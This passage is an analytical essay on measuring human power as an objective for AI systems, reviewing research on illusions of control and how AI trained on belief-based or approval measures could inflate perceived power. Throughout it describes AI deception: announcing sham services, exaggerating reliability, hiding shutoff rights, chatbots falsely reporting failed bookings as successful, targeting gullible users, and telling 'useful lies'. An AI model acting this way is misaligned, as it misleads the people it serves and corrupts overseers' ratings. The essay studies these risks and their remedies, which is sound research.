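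These results and the placebo slider can both be reconciled with the definition of perceived power. Someone who picks blindly among four chocolates believes that her choice affects the flavour, but she doesn't know which one is caramel. By her own beliefs, she has a one in four chance of getting caramel whether she or someone else picks, so her perceived power over the flavour is the same in both cases. A slider marked "popularity" is different because its label leads her to believe she knows which action produces which result. A sham option should therefore inflate perceived power only if people believe its label, and a large menu of services with clear names and descriptions has many such labels.

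### YouTube's feedback buttons

The controls in real products usually have some effect. Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, tested the buttons YouTube offers for rejecting unwanted recommendations. Their employer, Mozilla, collected data from 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension and together received over half a billion recommendations from December 2021 to June 2022. According to Screen Rant, "Dislike" cut unwanted recommendations by 12 per cent and "Don't recommend channel" by 43 per cent, so more than half remained whichever button people used.

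YouTube's "Dislike" button is nearly a sham option for a person who wants to stop seeing a certain kind of video, and "Don't recommend channel" is a weak one. But people did not believe they had much control. Mozilla surveyed 2,757 participants about their feelings of control and reported in its summary that people feel they lack control over what YouTube recommends.

A YouTube spokesperson quoted in Bonggolto's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds* objected that the study did not account for how the company's systems work. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) later got a more favourable result in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, using automated accounts that first watched many videos on one topic and then tried to get rid of it. Clicking "Not interested" removed 88 per cent of the topic's videos from the home page on average, but did little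 to the recommendations shown beside a video. Some of the difference from Mozilla's figures may arise because an automated account with one planted interest, repeatedly clicking the same button, is a much easier case than a person with a long and mixed history.

Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, and 44 per cent did not know that the "Not interested" button existed. If the button works as well for them as it did for the automated accounts, these people had an actual option that was missing from both their perceived and effective options.

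### Steered choices in magic and in the laboratory

Magicians call it *forcing* when they determine which card a spectator will take while letting her feel that she chose freely. Some forces offer sham options. In the "magician's choice", the performer asks the spectator to point at one of two piles, then keeps or discards that pile depending on where the card is, so she ends up with the same card either way.

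Other forces influence a real choice. For *Influencing Choice Without Awareness* (2015), Olson, Amlani and colleagues had a magician flip quickly through a deck and ask people to pick a card they saw. He let one card stay visible slightly longer than the rest, and 98 per cent of participants chose it. Only 9 per cent noticed his influence.

Subtler methods work less often. Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *Influencing Choices with Conversational Primes*, studied a routine in which the performer asks someone to imagine a card while hinting at the three of diamonds through gestures and turns of phrase. About 18 per cent of the 90 participants named that card, compared with the 2 per cent expected if choices were spread evenly over the deck. Those who named it generally said they had felt free and in control, and most could not say why they had chosen it.

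The gap between reported and real freedom is very large in the first of these experiments, but participants had no reason to want one card over another. A spectator who wanted the queen of hearts would have looked for it, or simply thought of it, and the hints would have had much less effect. Forcing shows how easily someone else can settle a choice that a person doesn't care about, but it is little evidence of whether the same methods would turn a resident away from the doctor she wants. Many everyday choices resemble the card tricks, however, because few people have a firm view on which of four bus routes to take or which boiler to buy.

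Experiments on *choice blindness* come closer to overriding what a person wants. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of face photographs and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants detected no more than 26 per cent of the swaps. In the rest, they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down, sometimes by pointing to features that only that face had.

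The choice did determine the result, but in reverse, as with the swapped button labels, so this is not quite a sham option. For a person's effective power, it is as bad as a sham, because she never got the face she wanted. The finding also weakens an obvious check on a belief-based measure, which is to ask residents whether they received the service they had chosen. If people can miss a swapped photograph seconds after choosing, residents will miss some swapped services too, although they would surely notice if they received a completely different kind of service.

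### Writing aids that shift opinions

An AI writing assistant can steer its users even when they are free to reject its suggestions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that was set up to favour one side and suggested how to continue their sentences. These participants were about twice as likely to argue for that side as those without the assistant, and their answers to a later survey shifted the same way.

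In two later preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested biased autocomplete suggestions on several social issues. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the AI's position, and most did not notice that the suggestions were biased or that they had been influenced. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect. Similar arguments shown as plain text changed attitudes less than the autocomplete suggestions did, so the arguments alone don't account for the shift.

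Anyone could have ignored the AI's suggestions and typed the opposite, so an estimate of effective power would barely change. A participant who wanted to write against social media could have done so with or without the assistant, but the AI influenced whether she wanted to. Because the measure counts every possible goal, whichever one she holds, it stays the same when something else changes her mind.

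Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, think this kind of influence could become general. They argue that an AI system built to satisfy people's intentions will tend to reshape those intentions, because people who want less are easier to satisfy. People could still falsely believe that they are the source of their own actions while this happens. In their simulations, an AI that could affect people's values changed their goals drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. But the simulated people were simple learning algorithms, and how far their values could move depended on how they were programmed. The writing experiments are better evidence that the influence exists, but much weaker evidence that it accumulates, because each participant used the assistant for only one short task.

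Mitelut and colleagues conclude that AI systems should evaluate their long-term effects on human agency separately from whether they satisfy people's intentions. That would at least avoid relying on reports from people who can't feel the influence. But the AI's own model would then have to determine which changes of mind count as a loss of power. A resident who changes her opinion after reading a good argument has also been influenced, and most people would not call that a loss of power.

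### Small stakes and underestimated control

Nearly all of these tasks lasted minutes and had little at stake. Klusowski and colleagues kept the prizes small, at 20 cents in their first two lotteries, because earlier work suggested that illusions of control are more common when less is at stake. If so, people would be harder to fool about their control over a clinic or a bank account than over a card. Residents would also have months to learn which buttons do nothing, whereas Hsu's participants had one minute. But many settings people use daily give no feedback. Someone who asks a company to delete her data has no easy way to find out whether it did, even after months.

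The choice of tasks also biases the evidence towards illusion, because people who have no control can only err by overestimating it. *Keeping the Illusion of Control Under Control* (Gino, Sharek and Moore, 2011) varied how much control people had and found that those with a little overestimated it, while those with a lot underestimated it. We would expect this pattern from people who are unsure and guess towards the middle.

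Guessing towards the middle would make power look more evenly spread than it is. Suppose one resident has 0 bits and another has 4, and each reports a figure halfway between the truth and 2 bits. They report 1 and 3, which still average 2, so the average alone would not reveal the error. But with ξ = 1, aggregate power P is −log₂(1 + 1/16) ≈ −0.09 on the true figures and −log₂(1/2 + 1/8) ≈ 0.68 on the reported ones. Nearly all of the difference comes from the first resident, who reports having some choice when she has none.

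## How an AI could raise measured power by changing beliefs

A resident with no choices may report having some because she guesses towards the middle. That error is an accident. An AI system whose developers score it by such reports would have a reason to cause more errors of this kind, and larger ones. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers select or reward the AI for a *belief-based measure*, meaning any estimate of power computed from the options people believe they have.
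2. The AI's actions change people's beliefs about their options as well as the options themselves.
3. Changing the beliefs sometimes costs the AI less than changing the options.
4. So the AI will sometimes change the beliefs instead.

An AI could raise measured power this way without planning to deceive anyone. If developers try several versions of a system and keep the highest-scoring one, a version that overstates what the town's services offer can get the best score just because residents believe it.

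### How well the premises hold

As defined, the more careful proposals do not satisfy the first premise. Heitzig and Potham score what people would achieve, so a false belief raises the score only if it helps people reach their goals. But an estimator needs data, and asking people is much easier than watching what happens when they pursue every goal they might have. If developers train the estimator to predict residents' answers to questions such as "Could you see a doctor tonight?", they have built a belief-based measure.

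AI companies also have commercial reasons to optimise for users' thumbs-up ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that these ratings cost a developer nothing and that satisfied users are good for business. Although a thumbs-up is not an estimate of power, it also depends on what the user believes she has received.

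The second premise is hard to deny. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) lists three ways to exercise power over someone: affecting how well their life goes, changing their options, and influencing their beliefs and desires. He argues that people already use AI systems for all three. Preventing an AI from influencing beliefs would make it much less useful, since it could no longer, for example, tell a resident that the clinic takes night bookings.

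For the third premise, we can compare a real service with a sham one. A belief-based measure doesn't rise until people hear of a new service, so the AI has to announce either one. The real service also has to be built, while the sham lowers the AI's score if people find out. The AI therefore does better with the sham whenever the expected loss from discovery is smaller than the cost of building the real service. If hundreds of people try to catch a bus every morning, they will discover at once that it doesn't exist. But a resident might need to appeal against a shutoff only once in ten years, so a sham appeals procedure could go unnoticed until long after the developers have computed the score.

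An AI could raise the measure even more easily by telling people about real options they haven't heard of, because it wouldn't have to build anything or risk being caught in a lie. It would therefore have reason to start with true announcements and turn to false ones as it ran out of real options people didn't know about. Developers who checked the measure only in the early months, when the announcements were still true, might conclude that it worked.

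The conclusion also requires the AI to try the belief-changing behaviour at least once during training, because training can't reinforce something the AI never does. Williams and colleagues found this condition easy to meet. They started with a model that behaved well in almost all their test situations and relied on random variation in its replies to produce harmful ones. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

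### Four ways to inflate the figure

The simplest method is to announce options that do not exist. If a resident has four dependable services and the AI convinces her that she has eight, her perceived power rises from 2 bits to 3.

Overstating the odds of success can raise the figure just as much. If k services each work with probability p and residents come to believe that the probability is q, their perceived power rises by ζ·log₂(q/p) bits. The exponent ζ gives more weight to reliability, so it also increases the gain from exaggerating reliability. With ζ = 2 and four services that each work half the time, residents who know the true odds have a perceived power of 0 bits, and residents who think the services always work have 2 bits. Doubling the believed reliability therefore adds as much as quadrupling the number of services.

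An AI could also conceal who can revoke an option. In the town, a resident who has never heard that the company can shut off all eight services believes she has 3 bits of power instead of 1. The AI could cause this without saying anything false, by not mentioning in the menu that the company has the right to cut people off.

Finally, an AI could keep people from trying options that would fail. Suppose a resident thinks of going to the night clinic, which is closed, and the AI mentions long queues and suggests a film instead. She stays at home and still believes that she could have seen a doctor. Her perceived power stays the same, whereas it would have fallen if she had gone and found the clinic closed.

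An inspector can check invented services and exaggerated odds against the facts. It is harder to object when the AI doesn't mention a shutoff or makes a true remark about queues, and both make the false claims less likely to be discovered.

### Whose beliefs are worth changing

Suppose developers use perceived power as I in Heitzig and Potham's aggregate P, which rises as the sum of everyone's 2^(−ξ·I) falls. With ξ at 1, if the AI persuades a woman who believes she has 0 bits of power that she has 1 bit, her contribution to the sum falls from 1 to 1/2. Raising a man's perceived power from 5 bits to 6 lowers his contribution from 1/32 to 1/64, which cuts the sum by only 1/64.

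The same one-bit change in belief therefore cuts the sum 32 times as much for the woman as for the man. If they were the town's only residents, persuading her would raise P from −0.04 to 0.91, while persuading him would raise it only to −0.02. If ξ were 2, persuading her would cut the sum 1,024 times as much as persuading him.

If the AI had to provide real options, this weighting would lead it to help the least powerful people first. With a belief-based measure, the same weighting also makes them the most rewarding people to deceive, since one believable sham option is enough to raise a person's measured power from 0 bits to 1. People with little power may also be less able to check, since testing a service can take money, time or someone to complain to. But people whom many services have let down may be harder to convince.

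The weighting also depends on how powerless people feel, which can differ from how powerless they are. A resident who has no choices but believes she has 5 bits contributes only 1/32 to the sum. Once the AI has deceived her into believing this, it gains almost nothing by building her a real option.

### Deceptive inflation

The closest formal result concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare examples of an AI's work and developers train the AI to produce more of what those people prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the people see only part of the work and have to guess the rest.

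Let G be the true value of one run of the AI's work and G_obs the value that the person expects, given what she can see. The run's *overestimation error* is

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

A *policy* is the rule by which the AI acts. Lang and colleagues say that a policy exhibits *deceptive inflation*, relative to a reference policy, if the person overrates it more (a higher average overestimation error) and it also looks better to her (a higher average G_obs).

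Suppose an AI tries to set up a telephone line for the clinic and succeeds half the time. A working line is worth 1 and a failed attempt 0. Residents always see a notice when the line works. Under an honest policy they also see one when it fails, so the true and apparent values both average 0.5. Under a second policy the AI posts nothing after a failure, and residents who see no notice think the line has a 60 per cent chance of working. The apparent value then averages (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8, while the true value still averages 0.5. The average overestimation error rises from 0 to 0.3, so the silent policy exhibits deceptive inflation, even though its true value for residents is no lower than the honest policy's.

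If residents took silence to mean failure, the AI would gain nothing by staying silent. Lang and colleagues found that suspicion matters in the same way in an example where an AI installs software and can hide error messages from the user. Training favours hiding the messages if the user is trusting enough, and in small simulations the AI's behaviour switched at the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

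Lang and colleagues' main theorem assumes that what happens fully determines what the person sees. Under that assumption, a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, *overjustification*, or both, compared with a policy that is truly best but doesn't look it. Overjustification means giving up real value to correct a person's underestimate. Their example is a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that she has worked, leaving no time to plan what to do next. In the town, an AI might overjustify by spending the bus budget on leaflets about the buses.

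The theorem applies to human power if G stands for the residents' real power and their ratings match the power they would expect to have, given what they have seen. It applies better to an AI that conceals things than to one that invents services, because Lang and colleagues leave out cases in which the AI tells people directly what the situation is. They mention an AI that manages someone's assets and falsely tells her they are growing, but do not analyse this case.

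A partial remedy is to interpret a person's feedback as a judgement of what she believed had happened. Ordinary training had failed in all four test cases, and this correction found the best policy in three, one of them by luck. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) continued this line of work. It represents a person's belief as a list of features and how strongly she thinks each is present, which is more manageable than a belief about the whole state of the world. The work is theoretical, and applying it to the town would require a good model of what residents believe about their services.

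### Models trained on approval

Later experiments produced several of these behaviours in language models, mostly with simulated users. In one task from Williams and colleagues, a user asks a chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training on these ratings, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to question whether the trip was a good idea. The first reply in effect told users they had an option that did not exist, and the second discouraged them from trying one that would fail.

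The booking task makes the third premise true by design. The tool always failed, so the chatbot had no honest way to please users. The task shows that training on approval can produce lying when honest success is impossible, but it doesn't show how often a system would lie if it could also do the job.

In another experiment, with simulated therapy-like conversations, only 2 per cent of users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and behaved properly with everyone else. Williams and colleagues had made the cues fairly plain by describing them as gullible or overdependent. Even so, training on user approval can single out vulnerable people without any inequality aversion in the score, because they are the easiest to influence. An audit of average conversations could easily miss this targeting.

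In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a chatbot that advised simulated shoppers who could not see the full product details. The chatbot could do well at this task honestly. A shopper scored 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that lacked the feature she needed, and up to 1, depending on the price, for buying a suitable product. As the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but the average score fell below zero, so shoppers would have done better on average to buy nothing. In one case, the chatbot told a shopper who needed 8K resolution that two products had it, when neither did.

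Competition can have a similar effect. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, then trained them on the versions a simulated audience preferred. Harmful behaviour, such as misrepresentation or disinformation, became more common in nine of ten combinations of model and behaviour, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Some increases were small. For one model, misrepresentation in sales pitches rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent. For the other, disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. In the exception, disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent. Selecting for approval can therefore increase false claims without any planning by the AI, but it doesn't always do so.

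Training a model to be warm can also make it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that this training raised the rate of incorrect answers by 7.6 percentage points, and by 11 points when users had stated a belief. The training did not target approval, so this is only indirect evidence about approval-based measures.

### How users rated real conversations

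In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the team had Claude models screen and classify the conversations.

They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't match her values. A single conversation rarely reveals all this, so they mainly rated *disempowerment potential*, meaning whether the conversation could distort the user's beliefs or whether she handed moral judgements or value-laden decisions to the AI.

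Situational empowerment differs from the ability to reach goals. A prisoner with few options can count as situationally empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his values. The study therefore can't show whether Claude inflated people's beliefs about their options, though it can show whether users reward conversations that may mislead them.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe cases of handing over moral judgements or decisions were rarer, but each kind occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of all conversations.

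Claude most often caused the distortion by agreeing too readily with something the user already believed, such as that relatives or intelligence services were spying on her, and rarely by inventing false information. Many of the doubtful claims were about other people's thoughts and feelings. Some were about the user's own identity or abilities, which is the closest the study comes to perceived power.

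Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the AI's words or judgements in ways that didn't match their values, and these users often expressed regret. People seem to approve less once they notice the harm, and a false belief can keep them from noticing it.

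The comparison doesn't prove that the disempowering content caused the high ratings. People who choose to rate a conversation may be unusual, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated more candid replies. Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer and supplies a training signal. This one was trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They designed 360 prompts to invite disempowering replies, and found that choosing the replies the model scored highest didn't make disempowering ones much more or less common. The model's signal was thus better than raw approval, but it did little to discourage disempowering replies.

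### Removing the incentive to act through beliefs

Liang and colleagues propose asking for ratings only after the evaluator has seen a simulation of what happens after the purchase, so a shopper who needed 8K resolution learns that the television doesn't have it. With this change, satisfaction and the true score both rose during training. Participants in a human study also made better choices and were more satisfied. The simulation may contain errors, but it doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by making false promises.

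This method is harder to apply to power, which includes options people never use. A shopper learns about a television after buying it, but a resident who never needs the appeals procedure learns nothing about it. Evaluators would have to see simulations of residents trying the options they leave unused, and the simulations would have to run long enough to show whether those options are later shut off.

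Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a more general method. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify what state it should be in and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The designer first predicts what the delicate part would be like if the AI took some default action. The designer then scores any other action as if the delicate part had turned out as predicted, while everything else responds normally, so the AI can't raise its score by changing the delicate part.

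In one example, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns a reward of 1 and a short route earns 10, but someone is standing on the short route beside a river. If the robot is an ordinary agent, it pushes him into the river and takes the short route. If its score is calculated as if he were still on the path, pushing him gains nothing, so the robot takes the long route.

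Treating residents' beliefs as delicate would remove the AI's reward for announcing buses that don't exist. But holding all beliefs fixed would also remove its reward for running real buses, because real services affect perceived power only through beliefs. A narrower version could ignore only the effects of the AI's messages and let beliefs respond to the services residents use. The AI would then have a reason to provide buses, though it could still favour services that look better than they are.

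Applying the method to effective power causes a different problem, which is that the AI would lose its reason to inform people. The woman knows of only one button, and a score that holds beliefs fixed would give the AI no credit for telling her about the other three.

Removing an incentive also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulated recommender system whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. The method slowed the change in users' tastes without noticeably reducing accuracy, but tastes still changed, as they did even with random recommendations. Similarly, residents might infer too much from a menu that nobody designed to mislead them, and an AI with no incentive to affect beliefs would have no reason to correct them. The method needs a prediction of what people would have believed otherwise. Experiments alone can't establish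 this beyond a single step, so the prediction depends on further assumptions or on the accuracy of a simulation.

### Whether manipulation can be defined

A simpler rule would forbid the AI from manipulating people, but someone would have to define manipulation. The essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that no adequate definition may exist. People ordinarily call an action manipulated when it traces back to someone else's free will instead of the person's own. But all desires have causes outside the person, and the better an observer can predict a person's choices, the harder it is to say which of them are truly the person's own.

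The essay considers several ways around this problem. One is to compare what a person wants with what she would have wanted if the AI had done nothing, but this also penalises true information, because facts can change what people want. Another is to make the AI indifferent to what people end up believing or wanting. The essay argues that such an AI couldn't explain anything difficult, because a good teacher has to notice when a student is confused and keep adjusting until she understands. Limiting the AI's overall impact also fails, because good advice can change someone's life as much as manipulation can.

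These objections are less serious for beliefs about options, because whether the clinic takes night bookings doesn't depend on any theory of free will. We can say that an action *inflates* a person's power if it increases the amount by which her perceived chance of reaching some goal exceeds her effective chance. This definition adapts Lang and colleagues' overestimation error and doesn't depend on manipulation or intent. Under it, the AI can still teach without inflating anyone's power. Telling the woman about her other three buttons raises both chances together, and reassuring someone who underestimates a working button only brings her perceived chance up to her effective one.

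The definition doesn't cover attempts to change what people want. When the booking chatbot questions whether a trip is a good idea, it may make the user stop wanting to go without changing her beliefs about whether she could book it or her real chance of doing so. The essay's objection applies fully to that kind of influence.

Researchers can still study manipulation without a complete definition. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It measures how often a model uses specific manipulative cues separately from how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. This is useful because the cues may not work, and a model may influence people without using any of the listed ones.

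Using such a list to filter training data is riskier. When Williams and colleagues had other language models remove problematic conversations from the training data, harmful behaviour decreased in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed.

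## Measuring what people achieve when they act on their beliefs

Filters stop only the manipulation they detect. A developer could instead choose a measure that doesn't reward an AI merely because a person holds a false belief. In the 2025 version of their design, Heitzig and Potham try to do this by using a person's beliefs only to predict what she will do. Her measured power depends on the AI's own estimate of whether she will succeed.

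### Two estimates of the same person's chances

Suppose a resident wants to reach the clinic before it closes. She can walk, which gets her there in time in 40 per cent of cases. Or she can wait for a shared car, which always arrives in time if it leaves, but leaves only if a neighbour joins her and the AI sends it.

The AI first works out how good each action looks to her. It uses her beliefs about what the neighbour will do, whether or not they are right. Game theorists often assume that people predict each other correctly, but Heitzig and Potham deliberately don't. The AI also assumes that it will itself take the worst action it has not ruled out. If it has committed to nothing, it might send no car, so waiting scores 0 however much she trusts her neighbour. If it has committed to sending the car and she thinks the neighbour has an 80 per cent chance of coming, waiting scores 0.8 and walking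 scores 0.4.

The AI then predicts her behaviour as a mix of habit and imperfect optimisation. With probability ν (nu) she does what she usually does, which may reflect a social norm. Otherwise she picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's score and β measures how reliably she picks the better one. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she more consistently chooses the action that looks best. If habit makes her walk a fifth of the time and β is 5, she waits for the car in 0.8 × 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 70 per cent, of cases.

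In the final step, the AI replaces the resident's beliefs with its own. It forecasts what other people will do, averaged over the goals they might have, and uses the response it plans to make instead of the worst one. If the neighbour comes only 30 per cent of the time, the resident's chance of reaching the clinic is 0.70 × 0.3 + 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.33. Under her own beliefs, the same behaviour would have a 0.70 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.68 chance of success.

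The table shows what happens if the AI changes her belief about the neighbour. In every row, the AI has committed to sending the car.

| Her belief that the neighbour will come | How often she waits for the car | Her own estimate of success | The AI's estimate of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 76% | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| 30% (correct) | 30% | 0.37 | 0.37 |

An AI scored on her own estimate would tell her that the neighbour is certain to come. If the AI is instead scored on what she achieves when she acts on her beliefs, saying this slightly lowers its score, because she waits more often for a car that usually doesn't leave. Telling her the truth raises its score, even though her confidence falls by nearly half.

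The learning algorithm also keeps the two estimates separate. In the first phase, the AI learns how people would behave if it usually responded in the way worst for them. It then holds this model of people fixed while it learns its own policy. This order also avoids a circular calculation in which the AI's plans and people's behaviour depend on each other.

### Labelled buttons and binding commitments

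In the earlier example of an AI that can do task A or task B, the person with two buttons made no mistakes. Now let p be the chance that she presses the right button when she knows what each one does. If the AI commits to a response for each button, she gets whichever task she wants with probability p, so with ζ = 2 her power is log₂(2p²) = 1 + 2 log₂ p bits. Her power is still 0 bits if the AI does A without asking, and −1 bit if it keeps its planned responses secret.

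At p = 0.9, commitment gives 0.70 bits and is clearly the best of the three. But it beats acting without asking only if 2p² exceeds 1, which requires p above 0.71. If she makes a mistake three times in ten, the AI does better by doing A and leaving her no choice.

In general, commitment wins when p is above 2^(−1/ζ), so the threshold is 0.5 at ζ = 1 and 0.79 at ζ = 3. This means that ζ, which Heitzig and Potham set to 2 mostly for reasons of symmetry, also determines how competent a person must be before the AI offers her a choice. The AI's estimate of her competence matters just as much. Without habits, p is e^β/(e^β + 1), so at ζ = 2 she gets the choice only if the AI estimates her β to be above 0.88.

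The AI can also reduce the effect of her mistakes by asking her to confirm. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper gives the example of a person who answers wrongly 10 per cent of the time and discounts each step of delay by 1 per cent. If she fails to confirm an order, the exchange starts again. Asking once is best, and it raises her discounted chance of getting the task she wants from 0.89 to 0.96. If A and B are the only goals, this is an increase from 0.67 to 0.89 bits. The 2025 version recommended asking twice because it left out the delay in the round that succeeds.

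Wrong labels are worse than no labels. If someone swapped them and, nine times out of ten, she still pressed the button she believed was right, she would get what she wanted only one time in ten. The sum would be 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, or −5.6 bits, whereas calculating it from her beliefs would give 0.70 bits.

In the world model, a *binding commitment* removes some of the actions the AI can take later, while an announcement removes none. The person in the 2025 design expects the worst of the remaining actions, so only a commitment can change her predicted behaviour. Her pessimism makes no difference in the button example. Heitzig and Potham show that if she averaged over the AI's possible responses instead, the unlabelled buttons would still look alike and she would still press one at random. The pessimism matters when she has an alternative that doesn't depend on the AI. For example, the resident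 who has no promise of a car will usually walk, even if the AI intends to send one.

Heitzig and Potham prove a more general result for one perfectly rational person and an AI that can commit itself to any deterministic rule of behaviour. The AI does at least as well by committing at the outset to whatever it would have done anyway, because the person then knows what it will do and can plan around it. The proof assumes that none of the person's possible goals depends on whether the AI commits. It also assumes that the AI can tell her everything about its plans, which Heitzig and Potham concede is generally impossible.

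One way for an AI with only a few buttons to choose their labels is to group similar goals. The AI starts with one randomly chosen goal per button and finds the behaviour that serves each goal best. It then assigns every other goal to the button whose behaviour serves it best, recalculates the best behaviour for each group, and repeats the process until the groups stop changing. Each button then stands for a set of similar goals. This makes good use of a few buttons, but a person whose goals fit no group well can find that none of the labels is much use to her.

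### Changes in the August 2026 paper

The August 2026 paper takes the model of human behaviour as given and no longer derives it from a particular theory of decisions. The AI needs only a forecast of what each person would do given each goal she might have. That forecast can depend on the AI's past actions, so it can include people's reactions to them. The mix of habit and imperfect optimisation remains as an example in an appendix, without the formula in which people expect the worst of the AI.

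Power can't be negative in Heitzig and Potham's 2026 version, so the secret plan can't score −1 there. If we add "neither task is done yet" as a goal she has already reached, each sum rises by 1. At p = 0.9, commitment then gives 1.39 bits, acting without asking gives 1 bit, and the secret plan gives 0.58. The ranking and the threshold of 0.71 stay the same.

Leaving the behaviour model open has a larger effect on the AI's reason to make commitments. The new proof covers a perfectly rational person who gives some probability to every action the AI has not ruled out. Real people often believe non-binding announcements. If a developer trains the behaviour model on data about such people, the model will predict that they act on an announcement much as they would on a commitment. The AI can then benefit from being believed without giving up any options. The old assumption was unrealistic, but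 it made promises worthless unless they bound the AI.

### False beliefs that help people reach their goals

An AI scored on effective power still gains from a false belief if it leads people to act in ways that help them. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that an AI might give people incorrect beliefs about each other's behaviour where correct ones would lower goal attainment. They expect this mainly where people acting in their own best interest end up far from the best outcome for the group.

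Suppose five neighbours all want a footbridge, and three contributions are enough to pay for it. Each neighbour gives only if she thinks her contribution is decisive, meaning that exactly two others will give. The AI privately tells each of them that exactly two others will give. All five give and they get the bridge, but each acted on a false belief, since four others gave.

The AI could have achieved the same result honestly by naming three contributors, telling each of them that the other two would give, and telling the remaining two neighbours that the bridge didn't need their money. All five beliefs would have been true, and two people would have kept their money. If people always did what they intended, the AI would have no reason to prefer the lie.

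The AI has a reason to lie if people are unreliable. Suppose that anyone who means to pay forgets one time in ten. The honest plan works only if all three contributors remember, which happens with probability 0.9³ = 0.73. The lie works if any three of five contributors remember, which happens with probability 0.99. Honest plans can't easily match this, because adding a backup contributor makes everyone else's contribution less decisive. The AI can add backups and still have people feel decisive only if it hides the backups from them.

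Heitzig and Potham's own example has two perfectly rational people who can each cooperate or defect. Each has one goal, with these chances of reaching it:

| What the two people do | First person's chance | Second person's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 1/3 | 1 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 1 | 1/3 |
| Both defect | 1/6 | 1/6 |

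A player should cooperate if they expect the other to defect, because 1/3 is better than 1/6, and should defect if they expect the other to cooperate. If the AI gives both players correct and definite beliefs, one cooperates and the other defects. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, aggregate power P is then −log₂(9 + 1) = −3.32 bits. If the AI persuades each player that the other will defect, both cooperate and P rises to −log₂(16/9 + 16/9) = −1.83 bits.

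An AI scored on a belief-based measure would tell each person the opposite lie, that the other will cooperate. Both would expect certain success, but both would then defect, and each would succeed only one time in six. With the useful lie, people expect to succeed one time in three and actually succeed three times in four. Measuring what people achieve therefore avoids the worse deception, but the AI still lies.

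### Beliefs that make themselves true

The honest plan for the footbridge also works by changing what people believe. When the AI tells each of three neighbours that the other two will give, the message is true only because all three act on it. If the AI had told everyone that nobody else would give, that would have come true too. Unlike a useful false belief, a self-fulfilling belief proves correct when the people who hold it check it afterwards.

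A person's beliefs about her own future behaviour can be self-fulfilling too. Heitzig and Potham describe someone who chooses at every step between an action that earns 1 and lets her continue, and one that earns nothing and ends all future earnings. Continuing is better, but how much better it looks depends on whether she expects to keep choosing it. If she expects to make a mistake soon, continuing seems worth little, so she takes less care and makes mistakes more often.

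With β at 0.275 and a discount of 1 per cent per step, the paper's equations have three solutions. Her chance of continuing at each step can be about 0.73, about 0.85 or almost exactly 1, and each figure is consistent with the beliefs that produce it. (The paper gives 0.52, 0.59 and 0.72 for this case, but these values don't satisfy its equations.) Continuing looks worth 3.6 to her in the most pessimistic solution and 100 in the most optimistic.

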